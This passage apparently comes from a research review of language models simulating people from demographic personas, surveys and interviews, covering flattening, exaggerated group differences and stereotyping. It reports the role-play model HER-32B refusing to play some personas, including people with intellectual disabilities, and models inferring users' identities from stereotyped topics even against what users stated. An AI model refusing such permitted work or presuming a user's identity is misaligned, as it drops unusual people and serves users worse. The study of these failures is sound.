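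CoSER-Llama-8B, a model fine-tuned to play literary characters, did worst on the personality test, choosing the neutral answer 83.7% of the time. Yet it used the widest range of answers of any model on the moral dilemmas, where Qwen3-4B gave every persona the same rating on 17 of the 131. A model that gives diverse answers on one test may therefore show little variety on another. Variety is also not enough by itself, since the role-play model MiniMax-M2-Her varied more than the human participants but covered only 6% of the human range and followed its personas poorly.

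The models that followed their personas most closely also exaggerated the differences between them. Xiao and colleagues gave each persona a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait, then compared the high and low personas using Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread within the groups. In the six model configurations that followed the assigned levels best, d averaged between 7.7 and 13.7. The researchers point out that psychologists already call a d of 2 huge, but that benchmark is too harsh here because it comes from comparing groups such as men and women, who weren't selected for their personality. The top and bottom thirds of a normally distributed population, sorted by score, would differ by a d of about 4.1, which is still well below the models' values. On a scale from 1 to 5, two averages can differ by at most 4 points, so an average d of 13.7 is possible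 only if the personas in a group give almost identical answers on at least one trait.

The design also explains some of the clustering, because these personas had only three levels to start from, while real people's traits vary continuously. The design does not explain why the models' free-text introductions mentioned gender in 89% of cases and country in 86%, but age in only 30% and social class in 23%. A model can convey class without naming it, for example through an occupation, so the last figure shows only that models rarely state it. Still, the pattern suggests that a few conspicuous attributes can dominate even when a persona has a long list of them.

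Sometimes a model would not play the person. HER-32B, another model trained for role-play, refused as contradictory a persona of an accountant with no education who was high in neuroticism and low in agreeableness. It gave as one reason that such a personality might not suit "a stable accounting career". Doubts about an accountant with no education are reasonable, but the reason about personality is a stereotype, since some accountants are neurotic and disagreeable. The same model sometimes refused to play people with intellectual disabilities, citing rules against demeaning portrayals. Both kinds of refusal remove unusual people from a simulated population, even though the second is meant to avoid stereotypes.

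Xiao and colleagues tested mostly small open models and none of the leading commercial ones. Within the Qwen3 family, the larger models exaggerated traits more than the smallest did.

### What large surveys find

Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, tested synthetic surveys for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They used digital twins, each given extensive data on one real person rather than only an identity label. The twins still estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith and colleagues' chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and also flattened opinion by making some answers look nearly universal.

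*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers with the results of ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values, and the personas varied by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer would have been. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

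In the example of the drivers and teachers, giving both groups the overall average of 6 is wrong by 1 point for each, while the model is wrong by 1.5. For two equally large groups, a model that gets the overall average right does worse than giving both groups that average only if it more than doubles the gap between them or reverses it. Compressing the gap is still more accurate than ignoring it. So a model that does worse than the average must be making worse errors than compression on at least some questions, such as reversing groups, greatly exaggerating their differences or missing the overall average. Ratto found that models rarely reproduced which groups differ most.

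The comparison favours the average in one respect, because calculating the average requires a real survey. A developer without one can't use the average, but also can't tell whether the group differences in a model's answers are real. On this evidence, they would often do better to ignore those differences.

### Why some studies find compression and others exaggeration

Ratto found that models compressed differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Other researchers have reported mainly one effect or the other, partly because they measure different things.

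Suppose a second model answers 5, 5, 6, 6 for the drivers and 6, 6, 7, 7 for the teachers. The gap between the averages is 1 point, compared with 2 among the people, so E is 0.5. The spread within each group has shrunk even more, to 0.5, so F is 0.22. Group membership now explains half of the variation in the answers, compared with a sixth among the people. Researchers could therefore correctly report that the model makes the groups too similar if they compare averages, or that it makes identity too important if they calculate the share of variation explained. Cohen's d measures the gap in units of the spread within groups, so it changes by a factor of E ÷ F, and flattening alone can make identity look more decisive than it is.

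*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' answers with real answers to ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. In an extreme case, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. An increase that large requires the differences between political groups to grow more than elevenfold relative to the spread within them. This could happen because the models exaggerate the differences between groups, understate the variation within them, or both. Exaggerated differences probably explain at least some of the increase, because the paper also found that models inflated differences between groups two- to fourfold in simulations of choosing which group to target, on both this survey and the World Values Survey.

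How models misrepresent groups also depends on the topic, though no simple rule fits. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), models answered for real American survey panelists and made groups look too similar overall. They kept differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. Ratto found nearly the opposite on certain questions, where models erased differences in access to services and other parts of people's lives but sharpened differences by education, sex and race.

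Models may exaggerate differences between groups when their training text strongly links a label to an issue, and understate them when the text rarely mentions the two together. That would fit the results on political leaning, since people write a lot about what liberals and conservatives think. This is still a guess, because these surveys did not examine the training text.

Instructions can also weaken the effect of an identity. In the moral dilemmas of *The Chameleon's Limit*, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings. But the prompt included an instruction to judge as an impartial observer, which may have led the models to set the persona aside. There were also no human answers to these dilemmas for comparison, so the low figure does not show that the models understated a real political difference.

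The format of a question can hide differences between groups. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave multiple-choice survey questions to 39 models and found that the order and labels of the options largely determined the answers. After the researchers corrected for this, the models tended to choose all the options about equally often. Such a model will seem to agree most with whichever group's answers are spread most evenly across the options, even if it has learned nothing about that group. Studies that use different formats can therefore find different patterns in the same model.

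### Whether better prompts help

One objection is that researchers cause this problem themselves by prompting with bare labels. This has some merit, since Lin's warning against essentialising identities applies to prompt writers as much as to models. If the label is at fault, a different cue should produce better results.

Wang and colleagues tried replacing labels with names that are distinctive of a group in US census data, such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man". People put their names on what they write, so a name should lead the model to text by members of the group more often than a label does. With names, the answers for Black men and Black women often moved closer to those of actual members, though not all the way. Exceptions included Llama-2's answers for Black men, and names helped less for White men and White women. The test used only two names per group, and many identities,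 such as having impaired vision, have no distinctive names.

Against flattening, they tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. The probability of each word is proportional to

exp(score ÷ T)

where T is the temperature, so a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense. Only then did its choice of words become as varied as people's, and the meaning of its answers still did not. Temperature makes every word more random, whereas people's answers differ because their lives do.

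Some developers use identities only to get a wider range of ideas, for example about how a product might cause harm. Wang and colleagues found that this doesn't require demographic labels. They compared labels with personality types, star signs, political leanings and short invented biographies with details such as a cat and a favourite meal. The biographies gave the widest range on three of the four models, and on the fourth, star signs and personality types did well. On one measure, part of the biographies' advantage came from models repeating the details in their answers. The test compared prompts only with each other, not with people, so it supports using such biographies for brainstorming but not for estimating what anyone thinks. The biographies do avoid one side effect of demographic labels, which is that GPT-4 opened some answers with "Hey girl!" when given the label "Black woman"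 and "Hey buddy" when given "White man".

Each demographic detail added to a prompt can introduce an invented effect along with any real information. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes tests that changed one detail about a simulated respondent at a time. The models' answers changed with every demographic field in the prompt, even where human answers did not support a difference.

Other changes have helped little or made the problem worse. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities over all the answers rather than one answer, the models still gave demographics too much weight, and larger models did so at least as much as the smallest one. Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering barely affected persona collapse, and fine-tuning on role-play worsened it in both pairs of models that Xiao and colleagues compared.

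A prompt that works now may not work later. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, found that small changes in wording altered the distribution of simulated answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. A developer who chooses the wording that best matches one survey may have found a better prompt, or may only have fitted it to those questions and that version of the model. To find out, they would have to check F and E on questions they didn't use to choose the wording, and check again whenever the model changes. That requires human answers from each group, including those hardest to recruit.

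Names improve a simulation because the model connects them with race, but an assistant that sees a real user's name can make the same connection. A user called Darnell who asks about a mortgage has not asked for an answer tailored to a Black man, yet the name that would make a simulated respondent more lifelike could make the assistant presume more about him. The assistant can serve him better by relying on what he has said he wants from the mortgage than on any label or name.

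## What a demographic profile gains on average and costs the individual

Ron's demographic profile also describes many other men, so adding it to a prompt may make a model's answers fit such men better on average without making them fit Ron better. Researchers have mostly studied this by having models predict people's survey answers or ratings, so most of the evidence is again about imitation.

### A test on 1,000 survey respondents

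In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about their values. They picked 55 questions, five from each of 11 topics, and had seven models answer them in three conditions. In the no-information condition, the model was asked to answer "from your general perspective". In the profile condition, it saw the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the dialogue condition, it saw a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments instead of the profile, and had to answer as the person in it.

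Accuracy here means the correlation between a model's 55 answers for a person and that person's own 55 answers, averaged over all the people. The homogenisation rate is the share of people for whom

‖m − c‖ < ‖h − c‖

where m is the model's list of answers, h is the person's own list and c is the centre of the person's group, meaning the group's median answer to each question. The bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The model therefore homogenises a person if it puts them closer to the centre of their group than they really are. Zhong and colleagues calculated the rate for groups defined by each of six attributes and took the average. To get a human baseline, they replaced the model's answers with those of another member of the group, who was closer to the centre about 50% of the time.

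| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, dialogue (average of both topics) | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
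| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles raised accuracy for five models, by 0.029 to 0.269, and lowered it for the two smallest. Those five models also pulled 55% to 83% of people towards the centre of their group. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model did this more.

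The pull could have been towards the middle of everyone's answers, regardless of group. To test this, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. For the five models that gained accuracy, the real rate was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled rates on all six attributes. They conclude that these models became more accurate by replacing individuals with group prototypes, and call this "alignment by stereotyping".

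The best model with no information about the person scored 0.599 for accuracy and the best with a profile scored 0.617, so a model that gives all 1,000 people the same 55 answers can come close to the best personalised one. Accuracy here is a correlation across questions, some of which use a scale from 1 to 4 and others a scale from 1 to 10. A model scores well if it predicts which questions usually get high numbers, even if it has no information about the person.

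### The best guess from a group label

Suppose a model knows only which group a person belongs to. It then has to make the same guess, c, for every member. If Y is the answer of a randomly chosen member, μ the group's mean and σ² its variance, the average squared error is

E(Y − c)² = σ² + (μ − c)²

No guess can reduce σ², which comes from the differences between members. The other term is zero only when the guess c equals the group mean μ, so guessing the mean gives the smallest squared error. An average also scores best on Zhong and colleagues' accuracy measure. Standardising each member's answers and then averaging them gives the single set of answers with the highest average correlation with the group's members.

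A model that made the best possible guess would therefore have a homogenisation rate close to 100%. It could lower that rate to the human baseline of 50% by answering like a randomly chosen member of the group, but this would double its average squared error to 2σ².

The table gives the squared error under different guesses for each of the four retired drivers from the earlier example, who rated their trust in doctors.

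| Guess | Driver who said 2 | Driver who said 4 | Driver who said 6 | Ron, who said 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, the average of both groups | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 5, the drivers' average | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| A random driver's answer (expected error) | 14 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| 3.5, an exaggerated driver | 2.25 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 20.25 | 7.25 |

Knowing that the men are drivers reduces the average error from 6 to 5. The predictions improve for two of them and worsen for two, and Ron's error more than doubles, from 4 to 9. The model's forecast is still reasonable, because nothing in the profile distinguishes Ron from the man who answered 2. The fault is in the input, or in an assistant that treats the predicted 5 as a fact about Ron. An assistant that treated it as a guess could ask him, or drop the guess when he asked for trial results.

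A homogenisation rate above 50% therefore doesn't show that a model is handling a profile badly. The shuffling test doesn't show it either, since a model that used each group's true average would tend to pass. Even a model with a good deal of information about the individual would usually place people closer to the centre than they are, because its best estimate leaves out whatever it can't predict.

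This may explain a puzzling result from a smaller experiment with GPT-5.1. Zhong and colleagues added statements to the profile based on the person's own survey answers, for example that the user strongly values family. The homogenisation rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suggest that the statements worked as further clues to the person's group. The statements may also have made the answers more accurate, but the homogenisation rate doesn't measure accuracy.

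Zhong and colleagues dispute the idea that models pull people towards the centre simply because doing so improves accuracy. The profile made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate, yet the model still pulled 69.4% of people towards the centre. This shows that the pull can occur without any benefit, but not that it is a mistake in the models that became more accurate.

### Errors that the group mean does not excuse

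The best guess for each group reproduces the true gap between groups, so this argument justifies flattening within a group but not exaggeration between groups. In the example, exaggeration raises the average error from 5 to 7.25. Zhong and colleagues found that, with profiles, five of the seven models made the differences between groups 1.03 to 1.77 times as large as they were among people. Qwen2.5-7B had a factor of 1.40, which may partly explain why the profile made it less accurate. GPT-5.1 had a factor of 0.95, so its high homogenisation rate did not come with exaggeration.

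Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, looked for the same error in models that rate texts. They had 23 open models rate how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were and how intimate tweets were, with and without a profile such as "Black" or "woman". They compared the spread of each model's ratings with the spread among real people in the group.

On a scale from 0 to 1, Black participants rated comments as 0.052 more offensive than participants did overall. Giving a "Black" profile to models tuned to follow instructions raised their ratings by 0.080, about 1.5 times as much. Women's ratings differed from the overall ratings by only 0.003, but a "woman" profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The "Black" profile moved the tuned models further from Black participants' judgements. Without any profile, these models were already closer to White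 participants than to Black or Asian ones. Before tuning, profiles helped the models for every group, which suggests that tuning introduced the problem.

Occhipinti and colleagues also found that a profile can improve a model's ratings for reasons unrelated to the group it describes. The models underrated politeness, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people, and adding a profile tended to raise their ratings regardless of whom it described. This brought the ratings closer to people's, but only five of 11 profiles moved them in the direction in which the group differed from the average.

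A similar effect may explain the largest gains in the World Values Survey test. Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 0.336 to 0.605 when the prompt included a profile, but that prompt also replaced the instruction to answer from a general perspective with one to personalise the answers. If the model did nearly as well with a stranger's profile, most of the gain would have come from the change of instructions.

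### Whether a conversation brings the model closer

Replacing the profile with a dialogue lowered the homogenisation rate for all seven models, from an average of 66.2% to 43.8%. Zhong and colleagues see this as a partial remedy for stereotyping. They argue that a short list of attributes leads a model to rely on a group prototype, while a conversation presents the same facts along with evidence about the individual.

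But five of the models were less accurate on both topics with the dialogue than with the profile. The answers from GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 moved furthest from the group's centre and became less accurate than they had been with no information. An answer far from the group's centre can be just as far from the person's own, as random answers often are.

One respondent was a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia. Llama-3.1-8B rated his confidence in elections on a scale from 1 (a great deal) to 4 (none at all). It chose 3 after seeing his profile and 1 after seeing either of his dialogues. After one of the dialogues, its written explanation gave his confidence as "None at all", the opposite of the answer it had chosen.

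The way the researchers made the dialogues also limits what a model could learn from them. GPT-5 played each respondent using the same demographic data, without access to the real person's values, so any attitudes or personality it expressed were invented, like Geoff's distrust of doctors. On average, the simulated user's first message already contained 71% of the demographic keywords in the whole career conversation.

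Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations from PRISM, in which the users could express their own views. Three of the four models gave answers that were 11% to 16% further from the group centre with the conversation than with the profile. The difference for the fourth, Llama-3.1-70B, was not statistically significant. These results make it less likely that the simulated users caused the whole effect, but the check measured only distance from the centre, not whether the answers were closer to those the users would have given.

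The effect also depended on the model and the length of the conversation. In career conversations, GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate was still 80.5% after three turns but fell to 23.6% after five, while Qwen2.5-72B's was 72.9% after five. All the questions were in English, the simulated conversations covered only two topics, and each respondent had taken the survey only once. Longer conversations with real people could still help a great deal.

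### When attributes help

A profile can help only as much as its attributes explain why people respond differently. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured this for ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. They used a regression to separate variation due to the text from variation due to facts about the person, which in some datasets included attitudes and habits as well as demographics. These facts explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings. By comparison, demographics, attitudes and habits together explained 71.9% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

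If R² is the share of variation explained, then the best linear prediction reduces the typical error by

1 − √(1 − R²)

compared with giving everyone the overall average. That is a 47% reduction for the presidential vote but only about 5% for the most predictable of the ten rating datasets.

Hu and Collier then had models answer 21 questions from the election survey as each of 600 respondents. Persona prompting worked better on questions where a regression on the respondents' attributes explained more of the variation in answers, and one of the best models captured 81% of the variation that the regression explained. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variation, the models often gained almost nothing from the attributes. These models are now old, but a newer one still can't extract information that the attributes don't contain.

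A simple regression might miss some of that information, for example if age matters only among people without a degree. A model trained on enough ratings could learn such combinations. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating of a text from the text alone, or from the text plus the person's demographic profile (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

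The attributes helped the model predict how people it had seen in training would rate new texts. The identification number helped much more, since it let the model learn each person's habits from their other ratings, and adding the attributes to the number brought no clear further benefit. The attributes made almost no difference when the model predicted the ratings of people it had not seen in training.

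The attributes mainly helped with people whose combination of attributes was unique. In the offensiveness data, for instance, 17 participants were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man in his fifties with a graduate degree, so those four attributes were enough to identify him. A developer who tests a profile on users whose data trained the model could easily mistake this recognition of individuals for knowledge about groups. Orlikowski and colleagues studied only American participants and mainly one small model, so a larger model might find patterns that theirs missed.

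Persona attributes seem most useful on questions that divide people. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) took questions from four surveys in the United States and Germany, choosing from each survey the ten on which respondents differed most and the ten on which they differed least. Six open models answered as each respondent, given five other facts about that person, which could include attitudes and behaviour. The researchers compared the distribution of simulated answers with the real one.

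Personas brought the models closer to people's answers on average, including on contested questions such as whether divorce should be easier to obtain. But the models came closer without personas on questions where people mostly agree, such as whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. On some of these, the added facts seemed to pull models away from a default answer that was already right, especially in the American surveys.

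Facts that correlated most strongly with the target question in the survey data worked better than those the models picked as important. This agrees with Hu and Collier's result. It also means developers can leave out an attribute if a small sample of real answers shows no link between it and what they want to predict.

Fröhling and colleagues measured only whether their simulated respondents' answers looked right as a whole, so the score would have stayed the same if the respondents had swapped answers. Personas may therefore do well on contested questions partly because they add variety, even when they get many individuals' answers wrong.

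A model can also respond strongly to an attribute and still get its effect wrong. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested small open models on American survey questions. In 57% to 70% of cases, the models correctly identified which of two groups was more likely to give a particular answer, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers split the human respondents in half, the two halves agreed on which group was more likely to give the answer 95% of the time.

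They also compared versions of the same model before and after further training. In six of eight comparisons, the version that reacted more strongly to personas matched people's answers less well. The more reactive version was always the one with more training, so something else about the training may have caused the poorer match. Adjusting the temperature to fit human answers made the models less confident, which removed almost all of the disadvantage. It could not correct the direction of differences between groups, because temperature never changes which group is more likely to give an answer.

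Zhou and colleagues also measured how far a model's preference between two answers shifted when they changed one attribute. The pattern of shifts in one model did little to predict the pattern in another, and rewording the prompt often changed it within the same model. In models without further training, adding a trait to a full profile had only 2% to 10% as much effect as using the trait alone. A developer who has shown that including "retired" improves a model's answers therefore can't assume it will still help in a longer profile.

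### Identities that nobody supplied

A model may still infer who the user is when a developer leaves out the profile. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 simulated conversations to test what three small open models infer about users from the topics they raise. In some, the user began by stating their age, gender, race or social class. In all of them, the user asked six questions about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. These topics were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically associated with a group, such as beer with men and miso soup with Asian people.

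The researchers examined the models' internal numbers as well as their answers, since a model may decline to state its assumptions about a user. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers which group the model had placed the user in. They also used prompts whose answers would reveal an assumption, such as a request for books or films about people from the user's background.

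When users had not described themselves, all three models inferred their identity, especially their gender and race, from the stereotyped topics. For some groups, the models did so even when the user had stated a different identity. For example, a model could treat a user as a woman because he asked about clothing design, even after he had said he was a man. The argument for using the group mean no longer applies here, because the user has already stated what the model is trying to guess.

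Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected this by using the probe in reverse, to push the model's internal numbers towards the identity the user had stated. That requires access to the model's internals and a user who has stated an identity. The conversations came from templates full of stereotyped topics, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens to real users or how much it worsens the help they get. Ron could at least object to a written profile that called him a retired driver. If the model has only inferred who he is from his questions, he has no text to read and correct.

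## How much interviews, life stories and survey records add

A demographic profile can't distinguish Ron, who rated his trust in doctors 8 out of 10, from a retired driver who rated his 2. An individual profile might distinguish them, because it comes from what one person has said. Researchers have made such profiles from long interviews, life stories, personality tests and hundreds of survey answers, then checked how well a model given the profile predicts the same person's answers to other questions. The model is still imitating the person in these tests, although a developer could put the same text in an assistant's prompt. The profiles improve the predictions, but estimates of how much depend heavily on the scoring, because a model can get many answers right just by knowing how people in general answer.

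### Interviews with 1,000 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer first talked with each person for about two hours. It asked for their life story, covered topics such as family, work and experiences of arrest, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The fixed questions came from the existing American Voices Project, so the researchers could not tailor them to their own tests. Transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

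Participants then took the General Social Survey and a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these two weeks later. To simulate a participant, the researchers put their transcript in a model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, as the study was first titled, became known for a score of 85% on the General Social Survey. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers calculated the score by dividing the model's accuracy by the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers. If Ron repeats 80 of his 100 answers two weeks later and the model matches 68 of the originals, its score is 68 ÷ 80, or 85%. In a revision from April 2026, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, the score was 83% with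 interviews, 82% with survey answers and 86% with both, compared with 74% for a demographic profile.

The November 2026 version reports plain accuracy on 150 survey questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 playing the participants. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, and the last column of the table shows accuracy divided by that figure.

| What the prediction uses | Answers matched | Relative to participants' own consistency |
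|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| A demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

A score of 85% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because giving everybody the same answers already scores 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% each description closes. A demographic profile closes about a twentieth of it, an interview closes half, and an interview with survey answers closes two thirds.

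Interviews and surveys contributed partly different information, with interviews working better for questions about background, work and religion, and survey answers for questions about attitudes. Park and colleagues removed questions that closely repeated something in the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

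Much shorter interviews might do nearly as well. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave an accuracy of 68.7%, so the model mostly used what people said rather than how they said it.

The richer descriptions also reduced flattening. The spread of the simulated answers was 70% of that among participants with demographic profiles, and 87% with interviews and survey answers. The researchers tested for stereotyping by checking whether a simulation agreed more often with the participant or with a prediction based only on that participant's age, gender, race and politics. Simulations based on the self-written paragraph agreed more often with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points, while those based on interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the participant,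 by 3.6 points.

None of this helped predict behavior in the games, in which people decided how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with a demographic profile, 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, and 0.28 when the prediction for everyone was the average choice. The simulated players stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money. What people say about their lives and values may not show how they act when money is at stake.

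### Life stories, traits and values

The paragraphs participants wrote about themselves did no better than demographics. A few true sentences about someone's background and personality may not contain much that helps predict their answers to 150 questions about religion, government and family.

One approach is to give the model a longer life story. Anamnesis, a platform for simulating surveys, uses a narrative backstory instead of a list of attributes. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reports that this produces a distribution of opinions closer to the real one than ordinary persona prompts do. But a realistic distribution doesn't show that a story captures the individual.

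Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, compared personas built from different kinds of information about the same people. Their framework, SCOPE, starts from a two-hour, 141-item questionnaire that 124 people in the United States completed. It covers eight areas, including demographics, personality, life stories, values, work and creativity. The researchers described each person using information from some of these areas, then had seven models answer questions from the questionnaire as that person.

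The table shows the correlation between GPT-4o's answers and each participant's own, averaged over participants. Participants with similar demographics gave only slightly more similar answers than others did (a correlation of 0.132). The last column shows how much the simulation exaggerated or understated this link.

| Description | Correlation with the person's answers | Link between demographics and answers, compared with people |
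|---|---|---|
| None | 0.448 | – |
| Demographics | 0.624 | 101% stronger |
| Demographics and life stories | 0.642 | 8% weaker |
| Demographics and personality traits | 0.656 | 76% stronger |
| All four areas used for description | 0.667 | 6% weaker |
| Life stories and traits, without demographics | 0.658 | 56% weaker |

Adding life stories to demographics barely improved the correlation, but it stopped the effect of demographics from being exaggerated. Personality traits improved the correlation slightly more but left most of the exaggeration. A description with no demographics at all predicted people's answers about as well as the fullest one. However, it made the effect of demographics too small, which is also an error if the aim is to reproduce a population.

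The fullest description may have had an unfair advantage because it included answers about social habits, which some of the test questions also covered. Like Zhong and colleagues' measure, the correlation also rises when a model predicts which questions usually get high numbers, which probably explains why a model with no description reached 0.448. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did not compare the simulations with the average human answer to each question, so it is unclear how much of the 0.667 reflects the individual.

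A description can also consist of values that a model infers from a person's past judgements. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a model read some of a person's ratings and write a value profile, a short text about the values that might explain them. Another model then predicted the person's remaining ratings from this profile. The original ratings were the most informative input, followed by value profiles and then demographics. The profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. A person can read and correct a value profile, which is much harder to do with a list of ratings.

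### Nineteen studies with digital twins

The tests so far mostly asked people about topics similar to those in their descriptions. An assistant gets requests about almost anything, so it also matters whether a description helps with largely unrelated questions.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, tested this with digital twins of people who had already answered 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. Answering took an average of 145 minutes. To create each twin, the researchers put the person's complete record, about 128,000 characters long, in GPT-4.1's prompt. People and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from whether they would share a news article to how they judged a company's surcharges. Some studies repeated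 known experiments. Others had never been published, so the model could not have been trained on their results.

The twins' accuracy was 74.8%, where 100% means a twin gave exactly the person's answer and each error counts in proportion to its size. Answering at random gave 62.9%, and the same people had scored 81.7% when they repeated some earlier tasks. Twins based only on 14 demographic facts were about as accurate as the full twins, and the small difference was not statistically significant.

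For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. This measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too, so predicting that an outcome is popular with everyone does not raise it. The average correlation was 0.197, and it was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers therefore nearly always reflected differences between people better than chance, but usually not by much.

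The complete records improved this correlation compared with demographics alone. In an extreme case, a question about lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%. Judged by accuracy alone, the 500 answers would seem to have added almost nothing.

A conventional statistical model had to be trained on answers to the same question from about 180 other people to match the twins' average correlation. Even with answers from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Peng and colleagues conclude that correlations much above 0.3 may be unrealistic with records of this kind. The twins have the advantage of being able to answer a new question that no one has answered before. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views.

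### Splitting an answer into its parts

A correlation of 0.2 could mean that the model misses most of what makes people different. It could also mean that people's answers are so changeable that nobody could predict them. Ahn and colleagues separated these explanations by splitting each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + general tendency + response to the particular question + noise

The item mean is the average human answer to a question. The other three parts add up to a person's deviation from that mean. The person's general tendency is how far above or below average they are across all questions, and their response to the particular question is the stable deviation that remains after subtracting that tendency. Both recur if the person answers again. Noise is the part that changes between occasions.

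Suppose Ron and two neighbours, Sheila and Colin, rate their trust in doctors and in health advice on the internet from 0 to 10.

| Person and question | Item mean | General tendency | Response to this question | Noise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron, doctors | 6 | +1 | +2 | −1 | 8 |
| Ron, internet | 3 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 3 |
| Sheila, doctors | 6 | 0 | −3 | +1 | 4 |
| Sheila, internet | 3 | 0 | +3 | −1 | 5 |
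| Colin, doctors | 6 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 6 |
| Colin, internet | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers see only the answers, but they can work out the other columns by asking the same questions again. Suppose that a month later Ron answers 10 and 1, Sheila 2 and 7, and Colin 6 and 1, so that the item means are still 6 and 3. Ron's averages over the two occasions are 9 for doctors and 2 for the internet, which are 3 above and 1 below the item means. His general tendency is the average of +3 and −1, which is +1. Subtracting that leaves +2 for doctors and −2 for the internet. Noise rarely cancels this neatly with real people, so researchers use a statistical model to estimate how large each part is across many people and questions.

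Suppose a program with no information about the three predicts 6 and 3 for each of them. It is off by 2 points on four of the answers in the table and right on the other two, so its average error is 1.33 points. That is a score of 87% by the accuracy measure used for the digital twins.

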